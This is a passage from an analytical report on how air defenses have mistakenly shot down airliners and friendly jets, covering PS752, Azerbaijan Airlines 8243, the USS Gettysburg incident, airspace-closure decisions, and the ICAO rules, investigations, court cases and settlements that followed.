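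The standby claim matters because four other airliners left the same airport on similar paths between 5:00 and 5:39. FlightGlobal called the reason the crew singled out PS752 "hazy". If the radar was on standby, the operator never saw the other four, and nobody had a chance to notice that the radar was placing aircraft incorrectly. If it was on, as the Canadian team thought likely, all four would have seemed to come from Iraq. The team reasoned that the operator would then have asked his superiors about them, as Iran's procedure required, and that the superiors missed several chances to discover the error.

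That reasoning is weaker than the team's confident wording suggests. The team's report cites no record of any such call. The reasoning also requires somebody to have correctly identified four airliners from reports that put them in the wrong part of the sky, without wondering why. Standby would have been a strange choice that night, but it explains more simply why the earlier flights survived. The launcher's recorders might settle the question, but Iran has not released them.

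### Why Canada blamed senior officials

The team's case against senior officials does not depend on those calls. Iran's leaders had attacked American forces and expected retaliation. They placed launchers on high alert beside the flight paths of an international airport, kept the airport open, and did not warn airlines. Their only safeguard was that the military had to approve each flight before it started its engines. In the team's view, those decisions made it possible for one operator's mistakes to kill everyone aboard an airliner.

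Canada was not neutral, since it had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to claim reparations from Iran. But Iranian officials had confirmed the alert and the placement of the launchers, and it was public knowledge that the airport had stayed open, so this part of the argument does not rest on Canadian intelligence.

Iran's investigators also gave a good reason to look further up the hierarchy when they warned in their 2020 report that if an inquiry merely removes the guilty individuals, the factors that led them into error will "still be lurking for others". Yet they treated the military's conduct as outside the scope of their final report, apart from a short account of what the operator did. They did not explain how the IRGC had trained him, what the rest of the three- or four-person crew were doing, or what his superiors knew about the flights in his area. The Canadian team had unconfirmed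 information that he may have been a Tor instructor. If so, better training for ordinary crews might not have been enough.

### Whether the mistake was understandable

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, thought this error was harder to understand than those of 1988 and 2014. In RUSI's *Destruction of Ukrainian Jet in Iranian Airspace*, written before Iran admitted responsibility, he pointed out that the airliner was large, slow, climbing through about 8,000 feet on a busy civil route, transmitting its identity, and in contact with controllers. Tehran is also far from Iran's borders, so other radars should have seen an American strike first. He concluded that the circumstances in which PS752 was detected could not "even semi-credibly" lead a crew to think it hostile.

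Bronk did not know about the heading error, which weakens part of this argument because it meant the airliner did not appear to be on a civil route on the operator's display. Hajizadeh also said that the air defense network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit. No American missiles came, but an operator who heard these false reports would not have thought the border radars were quiet. Bronk noted that a Tor crew was more likely than most to lack a full air picture, because the system was designed to work without one.

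His comparison still holds in one respect. The Vincennes crew fired during a gunfight, and eastern Ukraine was at war, but no enemy had appeared around Tehran. Since midnight, 21 airliners had landed at the international airport and nine had taken off. The operator had strong reasons to expect an attack, but the traffic over the city was ample evidence that the next aircraft would be an airliner.

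### What Iran could have learned from 1988

Iran had more reason than most countries to know that an air defense crew can shoot down an airliner by mistake. Its lawyers had examined the Vincennes shootdown in detail for the International Court of Justice, and ICAO had written its 1990 manual, Doc 9554, in response to the shootdown. The manual's most important advice was that military units should know which civil flights are in the air.

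Iran had adopted much of this. Its military ran a civil-military coordination center inside the civilian air traffic control center in Tehran to pass information on civil flights to the air defenses. At about 4:00 a.m. on January 8, the military also began requiring its own approval before any airliner started its engines, so that the defense network would recognize each flight. The center received the request for PS752 at 5:54, and the flight had its clearance a minute later. According to the final report, the center also had the airliner's flight details and civil radar data.

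Some part of Iran's military approved the flight about 20 minutes before another part shot it down. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the coordination center passed that information to the launcher's operator or his superiors. Iran has two parallel militaries, the regular forces and the IRGC, each with its own air defenses, and the Canadian team could not tell how well they coordinated. By the tests for lesson transfer, Iran knew this lesson and had adopted it in its procedures, but the procedures failed in an emergency because the operator either did not receive the information or was not persuaded by it.

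Diplomacy was not the obstacle here, as it had been in 1988, because every piece of information was in Iranian hands.

Other lessons of 1988 had little to do with a Tor, including Fogarty's recommendations on Aegis displays and range gates and the Navy's research on how a large crew in a ship's combat center shares information. Iran may also have lacked a way to query civil transponders from the launcher. Russian IFF sets are known to send queries in a different frequency band from the one civil transponders use, so a Tor's set might get no answer from a working airliner. The Canadian team could not determine what equipment this launcher carried. Some countries with old missile systems get around such problems by marking the civil air routes on the radar display by hand and checking them with headquarters. But on a misaligned display, airliners would have appeared outside the marked routes.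 That might have made PS752 look even more suspicious, unless the crew had seen several earlier flights and wondered why all of them were off course.

Iran's position in the 1988 case may have made the shootdown harder for Iran to learn from. Its lawyers maintained that the Americans had known they were firing at an airliner, and a country that believes this has little reason to ask how its own crews could mistake an airliner for a threat. Fogarty and Crowe had criticized Iran for letting an airliner take off toward a battle without a warning. That criticism was relevant to Tehran in 2020, but it came from the military that had fired the missiles, so Iran could easily dismiss it as an excuse. These are guesses about motives, since Iran has published little about how the IRGC prepares its crews.

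The investigators' 2020 report states that the military had since dealt with each link in the chain of events and reduced the likelihood of a repetition to "an improbable level". It does not say what the military changed, so another country could learn from it that a launcher needs realigning after a move, but not how Iran now makes sure this is done.

### Why the airspace stayed open

Iran could also have learned from MH17 that governments should keep airliners away from missiles. On January 8, Tehran fit the definition of a conflict zone in ICAO's 2018 guidance.

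Iran's official explanation is that its military assessed the risk of misidentification beforehand, rating it "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four airways in western Iran, and "low" for departures from Imam Khomeini airport. Controllers stopped using the four airways at about 5:15, three hours after the missile attack, but formal notices to pilots followed only at 9:19 and 10:23. Iran said it would have halted departures "in the event of a conflict". That condition is odd, because Iran had just fired 22 ballistic missiles. The western airways were arguably more exposed to an American attack, but the danger to PS752 came from Iran's own launchers near the airport.

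Several other explanations circulated for why Iran kept its airspace open. Hassan Rezaeifar, who was then leading Iran's investigation, said in a recorded phone call that a closure could have alerted the Americans to the coming missile attack. That might explain why the airspace was open before 2:00 a.m., but not why it stayed open afterward. Iran had also warned Iraqi officials hours in advance, expecting them to tell the Americans. Some victims' relatives and news outlets suggested that Iran feared investors would move their money abroad, or that it wanted airliners in the sky to deter an American strike. The Canadian team found no information confirming that Iran was using the airliners as shields and could not tell whether money had played a part.

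Hajizadeh said his units had asked for the airspace to be closed, but officials in Tehran had not closed it. The Canadian team could not confirm this. The foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called the choice "a technical decision as well as a political decision", which is probably true but doesn't identify who made it. Iran's Supreme Council for National Security, where civilian and military leaders meet, very likely made the final decision.

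The official explanation is consistent with how officials behaved before the crash, since they would have acted much the same way if they had believed the risk near Tehran was low. It is harder to accept for the hours after the crash. An Iranian airline pilot on approach had told the control tower that he had seen missiles, and senior IRGC officers almost certainly knew at once what had happened. Yet flights out of the airport resumed at 7:49, with a departure for Frankfurt.

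### Warnings that missed the airline

One government did foresee the risk of such an accident. At 3:40 Tehran time, two and a half hours before PS752 took off, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from Iranian airspace because of the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification". But Ukraine was not on the distribution list. The agency announced the ban on Twitter at 5:22, less than an hour before takeoff. Services that collect such notices usually pass them on, but only to subscribers. Ukraine issued its own ban that evening.

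The Dutch Safety Board had described this weakness a year earlier, and ICAO's website for shared warnings had closed in 2017.

Canada responded in 2020 with the Safer Skies initiative, which aims to establish common practices for sharing information about conflict zones, issuing warnings and restricting flights, and to improve how airlines manage risk. The initiative set up an international consultative committee and has held several forums. Canada also made its Conflict Zone Information Office permanent. In 2022 the committee asked ICAO's Assembly to review Doc 10084, the risk manual that followed MH17. ICAO published the manual's third edition in 2023 and ran regional seminars with the committee in 2024 and 2025, according to ICAO.

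### Binding rules and advice

Of the measures below, only the treaty article and the standards in ICAO's annexes bind governments.

| Instrument | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 bis | Binding treaty | Bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight |
| Annexes 6, 11 and 15, amended in 2020 | Standards binding | Airline operations, air traffic services and published flight information, including hazard assessments and conflict-zone warnings |
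| Annex 17, most recently amended on this subject in 2022 | Standards binding | Reviewing threats to civil aviation and sharing information about them |
| Doc 10084, third edition, 2023 | Advice | Assessing the risk of flights over or near conflict zones |
| Doc 9554, 1990 | Advice | Coordinating hazardous military activities with air traffic control |
| Safer Skies | Voluntary | Common practices among governments and airlines |

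The binding rules have become stricter since MH17, but the most relevant change, a duty to publish conflict-zone warnings, was not due to take effect until ten months after PS752 was shot down. Even if it had been in force, Iran might have claimed to comply, because the rule depends on a government's own judgment of the danger, and Iran's military had judged the danger around the airport to be low.

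The Canadian team noted in 2021 that there was also no clear rule on when a government must close its airspace. ICAO's list of its responses to PS752, which runs to 2025, does not include such a rule. Governments that closed their airspace during the wars of 2025 and 2026 had manuals to consult, but they still had to decide for themselves when the danger was great enough.

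## Drones, jamming and new misidentifications, 2024 to 2026

On December 25, 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 flew into an actual attack, unlike PS752, which an Iranian crew fired on while waiting for an attack that never came. The Embraer 190 was carrying 67 people from Baku to Grozny, the capital of the Russian republic of Chechnya. Three days later, Vladimir Putin said that Ukrainian drones had been attacking Grozny and two nearby cities while the plane tried to land, and that Russian air defenses were repelling them, as Fortune (2024) reported.

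### Thirty-six minutes near Grozny

Kazakhstan, where the plane crashed, published a preliminary report in February 2025. The timeline below combines the report excerpts in Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* with tracking data from Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* and details from a volunteer-compiled page, Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024*. Grozny is three hours ahead of Universal Time.

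| Universal Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:25 | The plane's broadcast position disappears |
| 04:37 | The crew reports losing both GPS units and asks to land using a radio beacon |
| 04:53 | The crew breaks off the first approach |
| 05:01 | Grozny's tower loses the plane from its radar display |
| 05:10 | The tower clears the plane to land |
| 05:11 | The crew breaks off the second approach and decides to return to Baku |
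| 05:13:31 | The cockpit recorder picks up a first loud impact as the plane climbs through 3,500 feet |
| 05:13:56 | It picks up a second |
| 05:15 | The airspace over Grozny closes, on the likeliest reading of the controllers' calls |
| 05:16 | The crew reports a bird strike |

Jamming drowns out the weak signals from navigation satellites, and spoofing replaces them with fake ones. Militaries use both against drones, many of which navigate by satellite. Flight 8243 seems to have encountered both, since it broadcast no position for several minutes and then broadcast a false one. Azerbaijan has said the interference came from Russia.

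The GPS interference removed the airliner's broadcast position as a clue for any missile crew able to receive it, and it probably kept the plane near Grozny for longer. With cloud about 800 feet up, the pilots had to navigate by a nondirectional beacon, a ground transmitter that shows pilots only its direction, so they had to ask the tower how far they were from the runway. The bad weather might have prevented a landing anyway, but both times they broke off, they were flying an approach they had chosen only because GPS had failed.

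GPS jamming does not stop a transponder from replying, so a launcher with equipment to query civil transponders could still have received the plane's code and height. It is unknown whether this launcher had that equipment, as was also the case with the Tor near Tehran.

### The order that closed the sky

Russia has a procedure called "Carpet" for clearing civil aircraft from an area in an emergency. In the recorded calls, a regional controller in Rostov tells one airport after another that Carpet applies to Grozny "at 15 minutes", within a radius of 50, presumably kilometers. Controllers in these recordings give times as minutes past the hour. At 05:16, for example, the tower controller referred to "the 16th minute". If "at 15 minutes" follows the same convention, the closure took effect at 05:15, about a minute and a half after the first impact. If the controller meant 15 minutes after the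 call, it took effect even later.

Russia's civil aviation agency said the airspace had closed because of the drones but did not say when. The timing matters because at 05:10 a civil controller was still clearing an airliner to land in an area where, by Putin's account, air defenses were already engaging drones. ICAO's 1990 manual had advised a direct link between civil controllers and air defenses. Russia clearly had a procedure for closing the airspace, and word of the closure reached several airports within minutes. The military either did not invoke the procedure before firing or did not alert the tower soon enough.

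### The diversion to Aktau

The damage emptied the hydraulic systems, so the elevator, rudder and ailerons stopped moving and the pilots could steer only with engine power. They asked to go to Mineralnye Vody, then to Makhachkala, and then decided to continue to Baku. Controllers read them the weather at Aktau, across the Caspian Sea, where visibility was much better, and the captain chose to go there. Makhachkala's controllers had said they could take the plane, so the transcript does not support the claim that Russia turned it away.

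The plane flew for another 75 minutes in this condition. It hit the ground near Aktau's airport at 06:28 while banked 35 degrees to the right, killing 38 people. Passengers among the 29 survivors described an explosion outside the plane. Because the plane had crossed the Caspian, Kazakhstan ran the investigation under Annex 13, and Russia, whose missiles were under suspicion, did not control the wreckage or the recorders.

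### What Kazakhstan has established

The preliminary report described holes of many sizes, some of them rectangular, in the tail, left wing and left engine. In an interim statement in December 2025, Kazakhstan's investigators said that warhead fragments had "presumably" caused the damage, but that they could not establish what the fragments came from. They found no traces of explosives on the metal, according to Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*. They also ruled out an oxygen cylinder explosion, which the pilots had suspected in flight. One of their working groups is using ICAO's risk manual, Doc 10084, to examine how airlines and authorities judged the route's danger.

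All of this is still provisional. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* reported that in March 2026 the investigators had their expert reviews and expected to present conclusions "in the coming months". The inquiry was still open after Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement in April, and no final report seems to have appeared by early December.

*Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, attributes the hit to a Pantsir-S, a Russian vehicle that carries guns, short-range missiles and its own radars. Like the Tor, it can operate alone and steers its missiles by radio. It is the sort of weapon a military would place near a city to stop drones, but Kazakhstan does not name it in its published findings.

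### Russia's changing explanations

The Kremlin first blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). That explanation was less evasive than it looks now, because the pilots themselves had reported a bird strike. But a minute after that report, the captain told controllers about a strong explosion in the rear of the plane. On December 28, Putin apologized to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russia had caused it.

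In October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded beside the plane. He blamed Ukrainian drones in the area and a technical malfunction in the air defense system, and stressed that the missiles had not hit the aircraft (Aga, 2025, *Baku touts reset in ties after Azerbaijan’s president Aliyev meets Putin*). Around the end of the year Russia's Investigative Committee closed its criminal case. According to Azernews, a leaked letter reportedly signed by the committee's head attributed the crash to bad weather and a failed landing. In April 2026 the two governments agreed that the cause was "the unintended operation of an air defense system" (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*).

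The Russian state has at different times blamed birds, weather and its own missiles, and it went back to blaming the weather after its president had admitted the missiles' role. The missile explanation is the one that fits the physical evidence. Describing the explosion as a near miss adds little, since air defense missiles commonly explode close to their target, as the one that brought down MH17 did.

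The malfunction is harder to assess. The recorder picked up two impacts 25 seconds apart, which matches Putin's account of two missiles. One missile might stray from a drone to an airliner, but two in succession, from a system that steers its missiles by radio, suggest that the launcher's radar was following the airliner. Either a fault or an operator who mistook the plane for a drone could have caused that. "Unintended operation" covers both, as well as a launch that nobody ordered. Until Russia releases the launcher's records or the crew's testimony, Flight 8243 remains a probable, but unproven, identification failure.

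### What drones do to the odds

A crew guarding a Russian city against drones has a different problem from a crew watching for an F-14 in 1988, because many drones fly low and slowly, as airliners do near an airport. A propeller-driven attack drone cruises at around 100 knots and an airliner lands at perhaps 140, so speed separates the two much less clearly than it separates an airliner from a missile. Ukraine has also converted light airplanes into drones, which still look like light airplanes on radar.

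Drones are also hard to detect on radar. The distance at which a radar detects an object grows only with the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects. If a drone reflects a thousandth as much as an airliner, a radar that picks up the airliner at 200 kilometers will pick up the drone at about 36. At 100 knots, the drone needs more than 11 minutes to cover that distance. But a low-flying drone may stay hidden behind hills or buildings until it is a few kilometers away, leaving the crew a minute or two. Operators can make their radars more sensitive to small, slow objects, but the radars will then track more birds.

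The number of alarms also matters. Suppose the hypothetical system from the start of this report, which flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones, is beside an airport where each raid brings 20 drones while five airliners are nearby. Over 100 raids, it would correctly flag 1,980 drones and wrongly flag five airliners. About 99.7% of its flags would be right, far more than in the peacetime example, so a crew would learn to trust it. That trust would make the crew less likely to notice when the system wrongly flags an airliner.

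Requiring more certainty before firing would not help much. Suppose that each drone that gets through kills five people and the airliner carries 67. By the earlier comparison of harms, a crew should fire only if the track is more than 93% likely to be hostile. A track that has been flagged once easily exceeds that threshold. Preventing the five mistakes would require either a second, independent check or keeping airliners out of the area.

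Drones also increase the number of crews who could mistakenly fire on an airliner. Large missiles are too few and too expensive to use on every cheap drone, so militaries spread guns and short-range launchers around whatever they want to protect. A raid with many drones leaves each crew little time to ask permission to fire, which puts pressure on commanders to let crews decide for themselves. These crews usually have the least information about what else is in the sky, like those that fired on MH17 and PS752.

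### The Gettysburg and its own jets

In military cases from the same period, identification failed despite good equipment and plenty of staff. Just before midnight Universal Time on December 21, 2024, four days before the crash at Aktau, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. One missile destroyed its target after the two aviators ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

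Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and they responded to that evening's American strikes sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders then switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

According to Seck, the Navy's 152-page investigation found that Link 16, the network over which the ships and jets share tracks, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it. As the jets came back, some radio calls went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser concluded that every friendly aircraft had landed. They labeled the two remaining jets "unknown". At some point someone mistook one of the tracks for an anti-ship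 cruise missile.

The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests an enemy depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. To use invented figures again, if only one friendly jet in 100 fails to answer and an enemy never answers, silence multiplies the odds of an enemy by 100. If half of friendly jets fail to answer, silence only doubles the odds. A crew that does not know its IFF is faulty will treat silence as strong evidence of an enemy when it is almost no evidence. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 had made much the same inference.

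The belief that everyone had landed was similarly harmful, because it ruled out a friendly aircraft as the explanation for a track still in the air. The flight schedule over Iraq in 1994 had ruled out the same explanation for the Black Hawks.

One of the aviators radioed "Stop shooting at us", and a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a missile, but the officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought Hodges's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

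The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on the organization. It lists as causes too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the captain's understanding of the situation firmly enough. The two ships had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. One official said they never had the chance to learn what did not work and try something else.

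Backup had also failed on the Vincennes, and the Navy's team training in the 1990s covered it. No military had studied that shootdown more closely than the US Navy. By the tests for lesson transfer, the Navy knew the lesson and had adopted it, but backup still failed aboard the Gettysburg. Seck's account does not attribute the wrong label to an automatic mode, so the case is not evidence that software chose the target.

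The admiral who oversaw the investigation wanted dozens of Navy units to receive the report. Other militaries have only the public version, in which the Navy has blacked out many of the conclusions. The aviators had already made some of the story public because they thought nobody was fixing the problem.

### Kuwait and Hormuz

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down by friendly fire over Kuwait. Early accounts blamed a Patriot battery, and later reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. If a Patriot was responsible, the incident resembles those of 2003 and raises questions about the system's software and its crews' trust in it. If a fighter pilot was responsible, it resembles the 1994 shootdown by F-15s over Iraq, and the questions are about what the pilot could see and whom he could ask. The early accounts may have named the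 wrong weapon, so they don't prove that automation failed again. In either case, two allied forces were defending the same airspace without reliably recognizing each other's aircraft, as the Syrians and Russians had in 2018.

Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on December 4, 2026. US Central Command's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Iran had just launched several drones and missiles at shipping and American forces nearby, and that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. Central Command has not said what the other aircraft was or how it chose its target. The case shows that misidentification still happens between aircraft of a single military, but the cause is not yet known.

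### Empty skies over Iran

Airliners fared better in the same wars. When Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, Iran, Israel, Iraq and Jordan closed their airspace within hours. Ten days later, Qatar closed its airspace shortly before Iran fired missiles at the American air base there. Governments in the region closed their airspace again in 2026. No air defense is known to have hit an airliner in either war, although both involved far more missiles and drones than the night in January 2020 when Iran left Tehran's airport open.

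In 2019 the Dutch Safety Board found no country except Ukraine that had restricted flights because of a war on its own territory. On a single morning in 2025, several countries did so, including Iran, which had left its airspace open in January 2020 when its air defenses shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752.

It is less clear that the governments that stopped flights in 2025 and 2026 were applying the lesson of MH17 and PS752. The attacks were large and public, and missiles were coming down near airports, so a government that had never heard of either shootdown would probably have stopped flights too. Airlines also had their own reasons to turn around. Iran's decision in January 2020 was harder, because closing the airspace would have meant acting on a guess. A closure before any attack would be better evidence that a government had learned the lesson. Qatar's closure comes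 closest, but Iran had given notice of the attack that followed.

No airliner was hit, probably because airliners had left the area. Fighters could not leave, and their own side fired on them over Kuwait and near Hormuz. If crews had become much better at telling aircraft apart, the fighters should have been safer too. The comparison is rough, since a fighter in a battle looks more like an enemy than an airliner on an airway does.

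Only the part of the lesson about keeping airliners away held, and it held in wars that came with warning. It works less well for drone raids, which can come on any night with little notice. A government that closed its airspace for every report of a drone would lose much of its air traffic. If it waits until the drones are close, airliners will still be landing for a time. Azerbaijan Airlines suspended its flights to Grozny and Makhachkala on the day of the crash, and to several other Russian airports two days later.

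## Inquiries, courts and settlements compared

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention makes the "state of occurrence", the country where an aircraft comes down, responsible for the investigation, even if that country's military shot it down. If Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 had crashed near Grozny instead of in Kazakhstan, Russia would have been responsible for investigating a crash caused by its own missiles.

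### How Annex 13 works

According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based, can each appoint a representative to the investigation. A country that lost citizens may only send an expert, who can visit the site, see the facts the investigating state has released, and receive the final report. Canada was in this weaker position after PS752. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. The investigating state can hand all or part of the work to another state, as Ukraine did after MH17.

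The only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010) states that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", and naming a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault. This separation is practical, because a pilot or controller who expects an interview to be used in court has good reason to say little. Police and courts can run their own inquiries at the same time, as the Joint Investigation Team did for MH17.

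All of this assumes that the investigating state wants to find out what happened. Canada's *ICAO Efforts to Enhance the Credibility and Transparency of Annex 13*, a 2022 paper co-sponsored by the European Union and others, argues that a state involved in shooting down an aircraft has a conflict of interest however it behaves. Other governments may see anything it does as an attempt to play down its responsibility or shift blame, and may then ignore even its sound recommendations. Canada had in mind Iran, which bulldozed the PS752 crash site before investigators arrived, according to Global Affairs Canada, even though Annex 13 requires the investigating state to protect the evidence.

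In March 2026 ICAO's Council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13, which addresses investigations by states with a conflict of interest. Under the new guidance, such a state may delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or other states to observe, and publish verified facts promptly. ICAO says investigators must also have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, published by the victims' families, attributes the amendment to their six years of campaigning.

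The amendment does not apply until November 23, 2028, almost nine years after PS752 was shot down. It also lets the state that fired the missile decide whether to hand over the investigation, and *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) points out that it contains no sanctions. A government that finds a standard impracticable can notify ICAO that its practice differs, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) notes. The rule on access to evidence is stronger and would have allowed Iran's investigators to demand the launcher's records. It would probably not have helped Kazakhstan, because its investigators have the wreckage but the launcher's records are in Russia.

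### What each state disclosed

| Flight | Main investigators | When the state admitted firing | Military data and crew testimony | Could outsiders check? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAL 007, 1983 | ICAO, twice | Within a week | Recordings in 1993; the pilot gave interviews in 1991 | Yes, ten years later | None from the Soviet Union |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | US Navy; ICAO | Same day | Both, within seven weeks, with deletions | Partly | $61.8 million to Iranian families |
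| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | Interstate Aviation Committee | Within about ten days, as probable; later disputed | Unclear | Partly, from wreckage and warhead pellets | $200,000 per victim |
| MH17, 2014 | Dutch Safety Board; Joint Investigation Team | Never | None from the launcher or its crew | The weapon and launch site, but not the crew's actions | None from Russia |
| PS752, 2020 | Iran; Canada made its own analysis | After three days | A short account of the operator's actions | Hardly | Iran offered $150,000 per victim |
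| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Kazakhstan | After more than nine months | None from the launcher | The aircraft, but not the launcher | Compensation agreed in 2026 |

A quick admission did not guarantee a useful account. Iran took less time than the Soviet Union to admit firing, but it still has not released the launcher's recorders. Of these states' militaries, only the American one published both recorded data and a detailed account of the crew's testimony soon after the event.

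Outsiders learned most about the weapon when the state that fired it did not control the wreckage, as with MH17 and Flight 8243. But investigators cannot learn from wreckage what an operator saw on the screen or heard from headquarters, which is the information other air defense forces need most.

### Payments without an admission of liability

Within days of shooting down Iran Air 655, the Reagan administration offered compensation to the victims' families as a humanitarian gesture. Iran wanted a legal ruling, and in May 1989 it took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. It also challenged the ICAO Council's refusal to condemn the Americans. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction.

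The two governments settled in February 1996. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The money was part of a $131.8 million agreement that also covered unrelated claims. The United States did not accept legal liability, and the court never ruled on whether an honest mistake excuses a state.

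Ukraine also settled over Flight 1812 without admitting legal responsibility. In 2003 it agreed with Israel and Russia to pay $200,000 for each victim, about $15.6 million in total. Siberia Airlines sued separately for its own losses, and Ukrainian courts rejected the claim.

### The MH17 rulings

A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022 and ordered them to pay the victims' relatives more than €16 million. Russia has refused to extradite the two convicted Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

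Australia and the Netherlands had meanwhile brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, a body of 36 governments that can rule on disputes about the Chicago Convention. On May 12, 2025, the Council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between members, according to ICAO (2025). It issued its formal decision on June 30, finding a breach of Article 3 bis. Russia appealed to the ICJ in September.

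Russia argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply to armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in wartime. If the court agrees, Article 3 bis could stop protecting airliners in wartime, when air defense crews are most likely to mistake them for attackers. The ICAO Council read the exception more narrowly, holding that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with the law of armed conflict. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state that started a war illegally cannot use Article 89 to escape its obligations. But he concedes that this argument would be hard to apply here, since no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

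In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that its appeal had reached the merits stage and that the Council's decision was suspended in the meantime, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The ministry says the investigators and courts were biased and ignored Ukraine's role. Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal* reported that Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the appeal "deplorable" and again demanded reparations.

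The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on July 9, 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. It found that Russia was responsible for the deaths aboard Flight MH17 and had failed to investigate them properly. The judges thought whoever fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Russia cannot appeal, but it left the court's parent organization, the Council of Europe, in 2022 and does not carry out the court's judgments.

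The judges left compensation for a later decision, and collecting it will be difficult. On September 30, 2026, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted proposals for securing payment of the court's awards against Russia. *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses these proposals.

### The PS752 disputes

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain sued Iran at the ICJ in 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. Iran contests the court's jurisdiction. In January 2024 the four countries opened a second case before the ICAO Council, accusing Iran of violating Article 3 bis.

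Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025) states that its forces shot down the plane in error, but Iran maintains that it broke neither treaty. It complains that the four governments refused to negotiate until it acknowledged a breach, when it wanted to negotiate about liability itself. The Council rejected Iran's objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Brazil dissented, saying that demanding an admission of responsibility did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation.

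Iran's appeal to the ICJ paused the ICAO case. The four governments filed their reply on March 27, 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). Nearly seven years after the shootdown, the governments are still arguing over who may hear the dispute, and neither international case has produced a ruling on Iran's conduct.

### The settlement over Flight 8243

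Russia and Azerbaijan settled much faster. *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (Петрова, 2026) reported on April 15, 2026, that they had agreed on compensation, less than 16 months after the crash. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said the two countries had fully resolved every question about the crash, according to Радио Азаттык's *Лавров*. The agreement does not bind Kazakhstan's investigators, but it gives Azerbaijan less reason to press Russia for the launcher's records.

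### Does liability make states hide the facts?

A state that explains its mistake in detail also gives evidence to anyone who sues over it, so the threat of liability might make states hide details that others could learn from.

Ukraine's conduct after Flight 1812 supports this claim, because the official account became less candid once the state faced a lawsuit. The government had accepted that one of its missiles probably hit the plane, but when Siberia Airlines sued, the defense ministry argued that it had not.

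Iran's case is more ambiguous. The lawsuits have not stopped Iran from admitting the error in a court document, though it denies liability. It still withholds the launcher's records and information about training and command. These could hurt it in court, but they would also reveal to its enemies how its air defenses work, so it would have reason to keep them secret even if nobody could sue.

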